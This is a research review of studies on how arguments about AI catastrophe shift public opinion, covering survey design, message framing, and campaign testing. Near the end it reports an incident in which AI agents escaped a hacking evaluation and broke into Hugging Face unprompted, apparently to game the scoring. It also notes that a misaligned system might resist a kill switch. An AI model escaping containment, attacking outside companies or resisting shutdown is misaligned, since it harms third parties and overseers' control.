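People who read an argument that AI could cause a catastrophe usually say afterwards that they are somewhat more worried. In most studies the average change is small, about half a point on a ten-point scale or a few percentage points of stated probability. The largest reported changes come from studies without a control group.

Many of these studies are several years old, and their participants had heard much less about the danger than people have now. In December 2022, 6.9% of participants in a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, named AI among three events that could cause human extinction in the next century. By April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the share was 12.3%, according to the Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*. The first study included Dutch people and the second only Americans,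 so news coverage may not explain the whole rise. By September 2026, most US adults had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development. Fewer readers are now new to the argument, so the older results may overstate how much it would change their views.

### Surveys before and after

Alexia Georgiadis ran the December 2022 study described in *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023). She recruited 500 American and Dutch adults from Prolific, an online platform that pays people to answer surveys, and divided them among ten surveys of 50 people, each showing a different news item or video. These included a CNN report about Stephen Hawking's warnings, a video by the YouTube star PewDiePie and a Vox article that made the case in 500 words. Participants ranked possible causes of human extinction and estimated the probability that AI would cause it within a century, both before and after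 seeing the item.

The mean estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% of participants moved AI up in the ranking or mentioned it for the first time, and this share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the item.

The study had no control group, which matters especially for the ranking. Someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will probably mention AI when asked the same question again, whether or not the video was convincing. Georgiadis also counted every move up as a success and every move down as "no effect". If a video changed nobody's mind, but 30% of viewers gave a different ranking the second time by chance, half of them higher and half lower, the video would still score 15%. The mean probability avoids this second problem because falls cancel out rises.

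Videos raised the estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did, but the items differed in much more than format. One commenter on Otto's summary credited the CNN video's success to Hawking's reputation. Another replied that most of the video was an interview with the filmmaker James Barrat, and that an article mostly about Hawking hadn't done especially well. With 50 people per item, a score of 40% has a margin of error of nearly 14 points, so most of the ten items can't be reliably ranked.

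The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven items, and added a question about concern on a scale from 0 to 10. Concern rose by 1.3 to 1.5 points after items from The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, and by 0.7 to 0.9 after two from Fox News. The Observatory suggests that trust in the source explains the gap, since more than 80% of participants trusted the first four outlets to some degree and about 58% trusted Fox. This is plausible, but the Fox video raised participants' mean estimate of the probability of extinction about as much as The Economist's item did. Prolific's users also lean left, and in a sample with more conservatives, Fox might have raised concern more than CNN.

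Noah Wilson ran a smaller pilot in 2025, with 80 people from Prolific and 20 friends and relatives. Each read one of four explanations, which took about three minutes:

- a summary of experts' warnings
- an account of how AI systems take their goals literally and seek resources
- an analogy in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, without being able to tell honest candidates from schemers
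- a story in which companies train away visible misbehaviour, AI systems learn to avoid getting caught, and people gradually lose control

After reading, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. The story had the highest average scores, but the differences between the four texts were small enough that they could be due to chance.

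Wilson concludes that influencing the public's views is highly tractable, but these answers can't support that conclusion. He had no control group, and he asked people how much they had changed instead of measuring their views before and after. Someone who was already worried may tick "more concerned" just to show they agree with the text. When AI Impacts asked people for a probability before and after reading an argument, only 20% gave a higher one afterward. The texts and samples differed, but the gap between 79% and 20% is large enough to suggest that self-reported change is a poor measure.

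### Studies with a control group

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander ran an early experiment on his blog, Slate Star Codex, and reported it in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016). He assigned each of more than 3,000 readers one of five essays, based on the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI was dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a computer simulation.

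The average answer to "how concerned are you about AI risk?" rose by 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Readers of the four AI essays were significantly more concerned afterwards than the control group, but no AI essay clearly raised concern more than the others. The essays changed some beliefs more than others. The average rating for how likely a superintelligent AI was to turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8, while the rating for whether human-level AI would become superintelligent within 30 years stayed at 7.3.

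Half of the participants answered the questions only after reading, and their answers were much the same as those of participants who had also answered beforehand, so seeing the questions twice doesn't explain the result. But the participants were regular readers of a blog whose author had written one of the essays, and 60% already knew the subject fairly well. One commenter wondered whether someone "less beloved" would have got the same result.

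A May 2024 survey experiment used a sample that matched the US population on age, sex, education, region and race. Participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, while a control group read only a one-sentence definition. On a seven-point scale, people who read about the risks expected AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life to be 0.80 points worse than the control group did. People who read about the benefits expected them to be 0.40 points better. The risk article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the benefits article did not lower it.

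As a side effect, the risk article made readers less inclined to think that science solves problems (by 0.22 points) and more inclined to think that it creates new ones.

This experiment provides only a little evidence about catastrophic risk, because the article mostly described harms such as surveillance and pupils who never learn to write. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so this rule may have left the other two groups more patient on average. After the removals, the control group had 1,330 people and the other two had 829 and 877.

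*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an earlier experiment that tested the effect of single sentences. Support for AI was 59% among people who read a sentence about social progress, 55% among those who read one that called AI dangerous and said it "could spell the end of humanity", and 58% among those who read neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference to opinion.

### Ten arguments and one about music

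Most of these studies compared whole essays or news items, so they can't show which reason for worry changed people's views. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a study for AI Impacts, Grace and Young (2024) tested short arguments one at a time. About 570 Americans took part across four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one argument, said whether they understood it, wrote what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

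Ten of the arguments came from *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), a list by Grace and Young. The eleventh was a control. The survey introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its conclusion was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

| Effect on probabilities | Argument | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Raised them most | Human non-alignment | People with far more power may choose a future that others would find catastrophic |
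| Raised them most | Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up dangerous technologies and put them in more hands |
| Raised them most | Speed | Events will move too fast for people to steer them |
| Raised them less | Second species | AI will dominate people as people dominate other animals |
| Raised them less | Competent non-aligned agents | Capable systems with the wrong goals will control the future |
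| Raised them less | Inferiority | People will hand over most decisions to systems that decide better |
| Among the worst | Black boxes | Nobody understands how trained systems work, so powerful ones may fail catastrophically |
| Among the worst | Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that can leave everyone worse off |
| Among the worst | Large impacts | AI will change a great deal, and large changes bring large risks |
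| Among the worst | Music (the control) | AI may contribute substantially to music production |
| Worst | Expert opinion | Experts put a substantial probability on extinction or disempowerment |

The three most effective arguments are about people who have too much power, dangerous tools or too little time, and none of them requires an AI system with goals of its own. This fits the polls in which Americans worry more about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting alone. It is a problem for anyone trying to explain loss of control, because these arguments leave out the AI system's own goals, which are the hardest part to explain.

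The ranking is uncertain because about 500 people were split among eleven arguments, or roughly 45 each. The music argument was third from the bottom at raising probabilities but third from the top in how compelling people found it. All eleven had an average rating between 2 and 3. Perhaps people judged whether AI would change music and overlooked the claim that this would threaten humanity. Grace and Young see the result as evidence against the idea that the public can tell a real argument from noise. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their probability from 26% to 0%.

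In the main round, 20% of people (about 100) raised their estimate, 15% (about 75) lowered it and 65% did not change it. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time. The average increase for the ten real arguments was 1.3 percentage points, much less than in Georgiadis's study, where people saw longer items.

### Why expert opinion did worst

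The poor result for expert opinion is surprising, because campaigners and journalists often mention worried experts before they give any argument. A simple explanation may be that the expert estimates in the text were lower than many participants' own. The text gave 0.4% to 5% as typical median estimates among the groups best placed to judge, while participants started with a median of 11% and a mean of 24%. Someone who had guessed 24% and then read that experts say 5% had good reason to lower their estimate. A commenter on the post suggested much the same explanation.

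If that is right, the participants lowered their estimates because they believed the experts, who were less worried than they were. The same text might have a different effect if it gave the higher median from the latest survey of AI researchers, or if it gave no number, like the Statement on AI Risk. An explainer who wants people to know what experts think would count a fall from 24% towards 5% as a success.

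### Sliders, buttons and text boxes

Grace and Young also varied how people entered their probabilities, and this changed the results considerably. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%.

People with a slider changed their answers much more often, in both directions. This may have little to do with persuasion, because someone who chose 26% the first time and doesn't remember it may land on 29% the second time, which the survey records as a rise. Buttons can miss even large changes, because someone whose estimate quadruples from 6% to 24% presses the same button both times. Grace and Young therefore expected fewer changes with buttons than with text boxes, and were surprised to find about the same number.

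People who answered with buttons also gave lower estimates before reading any argument. Young attributes this to the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%", which made low answers seem acceptable. The opinions people report depend partly on the answer format, as they did for the graduates who answered in percentages or in odds.

The average depends partly on how researchers convert each answer button, which covers a range of probabilities, into a single number. Grace and Young used something like the geometric mean of each range, which for 5–25% is √(5 × 25), or about 11%. Greg Kestin and Nate Soares used the midpoint, which here would be 15%, for their Harvard survey. Two teams that collected identical answers could therefore publish different averages, though a before-and-after comparison is less affected because the same rule applies both times.

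### When counterarguments came last

In the first round, far more people lowered their estimates than raised them, often while calling the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young eventually suspected that the cause was the layout, which listed one or more counterarguments beneath each argument. When they removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose slightly overall.

Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. A quarter of those who changed their minds went up, compared with about 57% in the main round, which had no counterarguments. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 40 people in one of the rounds. But Grace and Young changed the survey between rounds instead of randomly assigning people to see counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed.

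The counterarguments had an advantage because they came last and had no replies. Under the "second species" argument, for instance, people read that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't seem to have dominated them. Someone who believes that intelligence leads to power could reply that elephants, unlike people, can't plan a campaign against beetles. The survey didn't include this reply, so a reader might reasonably assume that none existed.

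Research on other subjects compares one-sided messages with two-sided messages that either answer objections or merely mention them. *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* found that messages that answer objections persuade people most, followed by those that ignore objections and then those that merely mention them. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, got the same order across 17 messages. A larger review by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe in 1999 combined 107 studies with 20,111 participants, according to *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. Outside advertising, it again found that messages that answer objections were more persuasive, and that they also seemed more credible. Merely mentioning objections did not make a message more credible.

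One explanation is that people expect a persuader to hide awkward facts, so a speaker who raises an objection unprompted seems more honest. A good reply then resolves the objection. Without a reply, the audience has a new reason to disagree and no answer to it.

### Honest two-sided explanations

The AI Impacts result doesn't justify campaigners leaving out counterarguments. An explanation is accurate only if it includes the real disagreement, and a one-sided text about AI catastrophe leaves readers thinking that the experts agree. The fall in people's estimates also isn't evidence that they misunderstood anything. Someone who starts at 30%, reads two good objections and ends at 10% may understand the subject better than before.

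But a bare list of objections isn't neutral either. Readers see a case with its supporting steps and then a series of replies that nobody has examined. A fairer text would give each serious objection the best available answer and say how much doubt remains, as in this example:

> More powerful countries have often dominated weaker ones without wiping them out, so a more capable AI system would not necessarily destroy humanity. But those countries usually wanted labour, trade or taxes from the people they ruled, and an AI system might need nothing from us. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters.

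The reply must be one that an informed opponent would take seriously. Writers can easily look balanced by choosing a weak objection and defeating it, and research on two-sided messages suggests that this would work. Asking a sceptic to choose the objections would make this trick harder.

Including counterarguments probably doesn't make an explanation much less persuasive. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including one-sided versus two-sided messages and stories versus plain argument. The differences were statistically significant but small. The reversal at AI Impacts was unusually large by comparison, which is a reason to expect a weaker effect in a larger study.

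The Harvard event came closest to a two-sided explanation with replies. Kestin collected objections from colleagues and people in AI safety and put them to Soares on stage. There was no second audience that heard only the talk, so Kestin and Soares can't show whether the objections and answers increased or reduced the rise in estimates.

### Fear and hope

People who explain AI risk also have to choose a tone. Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles said AI was advancing fast and could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. Johanna reused questions from 2023 polls.

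The fearful article raised people's ratings of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. The share of its readers who called the risk "extremely low" was a third of the control group's, and the share who called it "extremely high" rose from 2% to 9%. The fearful article also raised support the most for a six-month pause in some AI development.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not significant. People were more likely to support regulation if they felt more fear, thought regulation would work or found the article credible. Readers of the hopeful article had more confidence that regulation would work and found their article more credible.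 Both the fearful and the hopeful article slightly increased people's intention to read more or talk to someone about the risks.

Johanna acknowledges weaknesses in the study, including too many tests without firm hypotheses and a messy choice of statistics. The study also used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone may have produced an article's result. The evidence that emotions and beliefs explain the results is weaker than the evidence from comparing the articles, because the experiment randomly assigned the articles people read but not their emotions or beliefs. For example, a person who already favoured regulation may have been more willing to believe that it would work.

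Research on health campaigns offers firmer evidence about the effects of frightening messages. A 2015 meta-analysis led by Melanie Tannenbaum, with more than 27,000 participants, found that these messages work on average, and work better when they tell people that they can do something effective. In a 1965 experiment by the psychologist Howard Leventhal and colleagues, Yale students who read more frightening booklets about tetanus were more willing to say that they would get vaccinated. But only about 3% of students who read about the danger alone actually went for the injection, compared with about 28% of those who also received a campus map and a suggestion to plan a time.

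Johanna's findings only partly agree with this theory. People who believed regulation would work were more likely to support it. The theory also predicts that the mixed article, which combined a threat with possible solutions, would do best, but it didn't clearly beat the other two on any measure. The reason may be that the solutions were for other people to carry out. Readers may have been comforted to learn that people were working on the problem, but they didn't learn what they could do themselves.

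An explainer on AI catastrophe can offer readers few actions comparable to visiting the clinic. A better test would pair the frightening article with one specific action, such as calling a legislator's office about a named bill, and count the calls. Without such an action, fear might still raise support in a poll, as it did for the pause.

### Newcomers and experts

In the Harvard survey, as might be expected, the people who knew least about the argument changed their minds most. Estimates rose by an average of 12 points among people who had heard a little about the subject, 10 among those with moderate knowledge and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. They fell by an average of 4 among the ten self-described experts. All the groups started with similar estimates, so the event produced the difference between them.

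Alexander's blog readers showed the pattern less clearly. Concern rose by 0.8 points among those with little knowledge and by 0.5 overall, a difference he did not consider meaningful. However, only about 2% of his readers had never heard of the debate.

Specialists' views tend to change little. After Field gave AI experts short texts about AI safety, their concern rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance. They liked an extract by Stuart Russell on alignment best, though it may not have persuaded them. In a longer exercise, forecasters who were worried about existential catastrophe from AI debated it with forecasters who were sceptical. Their estimates of its probability this century began about 20 percentage points apart, and neither side moved substantially towards the other.

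A short explanation therefore probably has the most effect on people who have never thought about the subject, who are also the least able to judge whether it is good. If newcomers' estimates of the risk rise by 12 points after one talk, a fluent talk arguing the opposite might lower them by as much.

### What the studies left out

None of these studies tested whether readers understood the argument. Grace and Young only asked people whether they understood it. Someone who took "competent non-aligned agents" to mean foreign spies could still answer yes. An open question would have revealed that mistake and shown whether people who raised their estimates did so for a reason given in the text.

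Evidence on whether the effects last comes almost entirely from Alexander's experiment. He surveyed his readers again after a month, and about two-thirds of the increase in concern remained. However, only 2,347 of the 3,627 participants came back, and those who did may have cared more about AI. They also kept reading a blog where the subject often came up. A Prolific user who spends three minutes on a text and never encounters the subject again could easily forget the text within a week.

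Nearly everyone in these studies had agreed to read or listen. Prolific pays its participants, Alexander's readers volunteered, and the Harvard audience chose to attend a talk on a book with "everyone dies" in the title. Most people who see an article about AI catastrophe scroll past it. To include them, researchers could send a leaflet to a random half of a town's households and later survey people in both halves, whether or not they had read it.

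The effect would be hard to detect. If a tenth of the recipients read the leaflet, and reading it raised their estimates by 5 percentage points, the average across all recipients would rise by 0.5 points. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible when some people answer 1% and others 60%, the researchers would need about 19,000 answers from each half of the town to distinguish the leaflet's effect from chance.

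## Whether to begin with present harms or with catastrophe

Anyone writing a leaflet about AI risk has to decide whether to open with present harms, such as lost jobs and chatbots that harm children, or with human extinction. AI researchers and campaigners disagree on this, partly because they want different things from the reader.

### Three positions

Some critics think that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) collects several examples. Timnit Gebru regards the warnings as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would rather focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and loss of privacy. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other and lets a few technology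 executives dominate the debate about regulation.

The best argument for beginning with present harms is that attention is limited. If a parliamentary committee can hold ten hearings on AI in a year and spends six on superintelligence, it has four left for fraud, bias and surveillance. AI companies may welcome the focus on superintelligence, since rules for machines that don't exist yet cost them nothing today. But the argument about limited attention can suit companies too. Nick Clegg made it while he was president of global affairs at Meta.

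Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, accept that AI could cause extinction but advise campaigners to start with harms that already affect voters. They argue that governments act when many voters care about an issue, and that voters respond most to what affects their own lives. Public anger over teenage suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and legal liability for developers. The same rules might later help to prevent a catastrophe. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security eventually became one agenda.

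Others think the catastrophic claim should come first and in plain words. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares did this with the title of their book. In a 2025 online post, Soares urged others to say openly what they believe about the danger, because listeners notice when a speaker seems embarrassed by the belief. The strongest reason for being direct is that trial and error may not work. Legislators can regulate biased hiring software after the first scandals and amend the law if it fails. But Swoboda and colleagues note that if superintelligent AI does threaten human survival, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. A message about jobs doesn't convey this, and voters who have heard only about jobs have little reason to support a measure as drastic as halting development.

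Trippenbach and colleagues mainly want people to act, whereas Soares wants them to understand and believe a particular claim. Evidence that one approach works is therefore not always evidence against the other.

### What extinction headlines do to other worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments that tested whether news about extinction makes people care less about present harms. The experiments ran in 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

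Hoes and Gilardi had participants read five headlines with short opening texts on a single topic, which was either existential risk, present harms or benefits. A control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI is of causing certain outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years and how large their impact would be.

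The table shows how the extinction headlines changed average ratings, compared with the control group.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
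| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted values are stricter because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies.

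If extinction headlines distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. They rose in five of the six comparisons, though only one rise was clearly more than chance. In the second study, the impact rating fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed the 5% significance threshold and so shouldn't count as proof that the headlines had no effect.

The larger third study did not repeat the fall. Its p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the true effect there could have been anything from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4. The two studies differ by more than chance would easily produce. Half of the second study's sample was British, and each participant rated one statement of each kind, while those in the third study rated all of them. Either difference may have mattered. People who had just read about the end of humanity may also have rated the impact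 of biased software lower by comparison, without caring less about it.

Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. Oddly, they rated the impact of the two about equally. The scale stopped at 10, which left little room to rate existential harms above serious present ones, but some participants may also not have been picturing everyone's death.

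Reading five headlines is reasonably similar to scrolling through the news, and the experiments are good evidence that such headlines don't make individuals dismiss present harms. They are much weaker evidence about institutions, because a minister has to choose which danger to put first on the agenda, while a participant can rate every danger a 9. Critics such as Gebru worry mostly about what legislators, journalists and funders do over months or years.

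The evidence on institutions is thinner, but it also gives the distraction argument little support. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. In 2025 he signed a law on catastrophic risk and another on companion chatbots within weeks of each other. Funding for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023, a few months after the Statement on AI Risk, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years.

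None of this shows what would have happened if nobody had talked about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing about existential risk. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

### Which messages people find compelling

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their own advice on 1,063 Americans in an online survey on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. The researchers wanted to find messages that would make people sign a petition or contact their local representative.

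Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person sees several messages and picks the most and least compelling. A simple score for each message is the number of "most" picks minus the number of "least" picks, divided by the number of people who saw it.

| Invented example | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | (5 − 1) / 10 = +0.4 |
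| Children | 3 | 1 | (3 − 1) / 10 = +0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | (1 − 3) / 10 = −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | (1 − 5) / 10 = −0.4 |

Someone who picks the jobs message as most compelling and the extinction message as least must rank the children and weapons messages in between. These two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only children against weapons. In a full study, participants see many different sets of four messages, and the researchers combine their choices into one score per message. The method also stops participants from calling everything very important, as they can on a rating scale.

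Jobs had the highest average score of the six themes. The children theme also did very well, and its three messages had the most consistent scores. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Participants were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling. Existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract calls it the lowest theme "across all demographics", but the results section ranks it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, and worst or second-worst in most other groups.

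The middling result for weapons complicates the paper's argument, because weapons of mass destruction are also a catastrophic danger. People may prefer messages about dangers they can picture, whether or not those dangers are present ones. When a theme has only three messages, the wording of one can also shift the average. One message about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt what was real lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. Different wording might have changed the score for extinction as well.

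### What a ranking leaves out

MaxDiff scores are relative, so some message has to come last even if all of them work. Suppose 60% of people in one town would sign a petition about jobs and 55% would sign one about extinction, while in another town the figures are 6% and 1%. Both towns might well rank jobs above extinction, but a campaigner could use either message in the first town and should probably drop extinction in the second.

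The ranking also doesn't measure belief, since a person may be convinced that AI could kill everyone and still find a message about their own job more compelling. No one tested whether participants understood the messages.

The survey didn't measure whether anyone signed a petition or called a legislator, although the advice is meant to prompt that kind of action. The focus groups also gave a reason to doubt the winning theme, since participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Hardly anyone compares four slogans side by side outside a survey, and the messaging strategist Anat Shenker-Osorio complains more broadly that most message tests, MaxDiff included, fail to reflect how people encounter campaigns (summarised on the page for the Cross Tabs podcast episode *Say What You're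 For, with Anat Shenker-Osorio*, 2025).

The authors also have an interest in the result. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to make the public care about responsible AI. Jai Bhambra is at Blue State, an agency that runs campaigns for political and charitable clients, and Rowan Emslie is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. The ranking may still be right, but an independent repeat would be useful.

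Some of the paper's case rests on an earlier survey, Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which covered more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. When asked about particular effects of AI, 60% were concerned about relationships and 57% about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues mention that concern about loss of control was also around 60% in various polls, including this one. Since people worry about loss of control when pollsters ask about it, a lack of worry can't be the whole reason that extinction messages did badly.

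### Whether people avoid thoughts of death

Trippenbach and colleagues think that human psychology keeps people from accepting warnings of catastrophe. Their main explanation is terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death by clinging to the views they already have. On this account, a phrase such as "everyone dies" gets most people's attention but then leads them to dismiss the warning.

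The paper acknowledges that it has no direct evidence of this for AI. The theory also has weaker support than the paper suggests. In Many Labs 4, a project published in 2022, 17 laboratories tried and failed to reproduce a classic finding from the theory, although some of the theory's defenders dispute the analysis.

Some of the paper's own evidence doesn't fit well either. Google searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025 after news of a 16-year-old's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. A footnote discusses *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that changed attitudes. Trippenbach and colleagues explain this exception by saying that many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. In the experiment on tone described earlier, the frightening article raised concern about existential risk more than the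 hopeful one did.

Their explanation for *The Day After* may also be enough for AI. They cite research showing that people engage more easily with information they can relate to their own experience, and no one has experienced an AI takeover. If the obstacle is a lack of examples, messages about catastrophe should work better once there is one, but if it is fear of death, an example should make little difference or make the messages less effective.

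### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test of how well they could hack and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person had told them to attack the company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

Engagious, an American firm that tests messages for companies and campaigns, was in the middle of a project on AI risk at the time. It used dial tests, in which people continuously turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about a script as they watch or listen to it. Researchers can then see which sentences raised or lowered the average. The firm says in *We solve messaging challenges* that it uses these reactions to find out why a message did or didn't move people. Since 2020 Engagious has run its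 dial tests online, so people from different regions can join the same group.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a two-page memo, describes a first round on 28 and 29 July and a second on 13 and 20 August. The participants were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The staged message that Engagious recommends has four steps:

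1. Current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. Emerging problems: the Hugging Face incident.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Government action: official tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch", stronger export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass their own laws if Congress does nothing, and more local say over data centres.

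In the first round, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to argue that people should take catastrophe seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified. According to the memo, the change made the script considerably more persuasive, and people no longer saw the future problems as implausible fearmongering.

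This fits the idea that people lacked an example. It also makes sense that the company heads did badly, since listeners can ask why someone who believes AI might kill everyone is selling it. People don't have to trust a speaker's motives in the same way to be persuaded by an incident.

But the evidence is weak. The memo doesn't give the number of participants, the dial scores or the client's name. If each of the four groups had ten people, a common size for a focus group, each round included 20 conservatives. If half of the conservatives in one round held an opinion, the share in the other round would have to differ by about 31 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. People in a focus group also hear each other's answers, so 20 opinions from focus groups are weaker evidence than 20 separate interviews.

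Engagious also changed more than one thing between the rounds. The second script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe about themselves, with one that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Either change might have made the whole script more credible. Engagious also tested an opposing script about miraculous gains in health, food and the economy, but describes most of its arguments as weak, so the staged message has not yet been tested against strong opposing arguments.

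In the first round, participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to the general idea of more regulation. A campaigner may therefore not need to mention extinction to win support for those six policies, but still needs to mention it to help people understand the danger or to win support for something much stricter.

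### Separate problems in one story

A staged message presents several harms as one story, and listeners may conclude that the harms share a cause or a remedy. Sometimes they do. A company in a hurry may skip tests that would have caught a chatbot's dangerous advice to a teenager, and the same hurry could one day lead it to release a far more capable system without enough testing. But the noise and water use of a data centre have almost nothing to do with how a trained system might come to pursue the wrong goal.

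The remedies in the Engagious message are even more mixed. Official tests and incident reports could plausibly help with both present and future harms. A town that votes against a data centre may protect its water supply, but the company can build elsewhere and train the same model. The kill switch is the most likely to mislead. It is a sensible remedy for a faulty product, but a capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to stop people from using the switch. A listener who thinks the switch is a complete answer hasn't understood the danger, even if they rated the message highly.

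The Hugging Face incident is evidence that AI agents can leave a test and attack an outside company without being told to. It isn't evidence that future systems will be able to defeat every attempt to stop them, and OpenAI did contain these agents. A script that goes straight from the incident to human extinction skips that premise, which is the one researchers disagree on most. The memo reports that what people had seen as conjecture in the first round "became reality in Round 2", which is true of the escape but not of the catastrophe.

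Trippenbach and colleagues face the same problem over a longer period. They admit that a campaign about children could stall at age limits or parental controls, which would calm the public and leave catastrophic risk where it was. Their answer is that campaigners must deliberately connect each present harm to broader rules. The honest way to do that is to say where the connection ends, for example:

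> Age limits may protect children from today's chatbots, but different rules would be needed to stop a more capable system from escaping its developers' control.

This takes two sentences and would probably slow the message somewhat, though nobody has measured by how much. A researcher could include the two sentences for half of the participants, then ask everyone whether a ban on new data centres, or a kill switch, would be enough to prevent loss of control.

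### After the autumn of 2026

Trippenbach and colleagues collected their answers in October 2025, and Hoes and Gilardi collected theirs more than a year earlier. Since then, people have heard about the Hugging Face incident and about AI companies calling for slower development, so the older results may no longer hold.

AI seems to rank higher among public concerns than it did in Seismic's survey. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June on a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Futurion (2026) reported on a Swedish follow-up to Seismic's survey, which found Swedes more negative about AI's effects than people in the five original countries had been a year earlier. Sweden wasn't in the first survey, though, so the difference may reflect the country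 more than the year.

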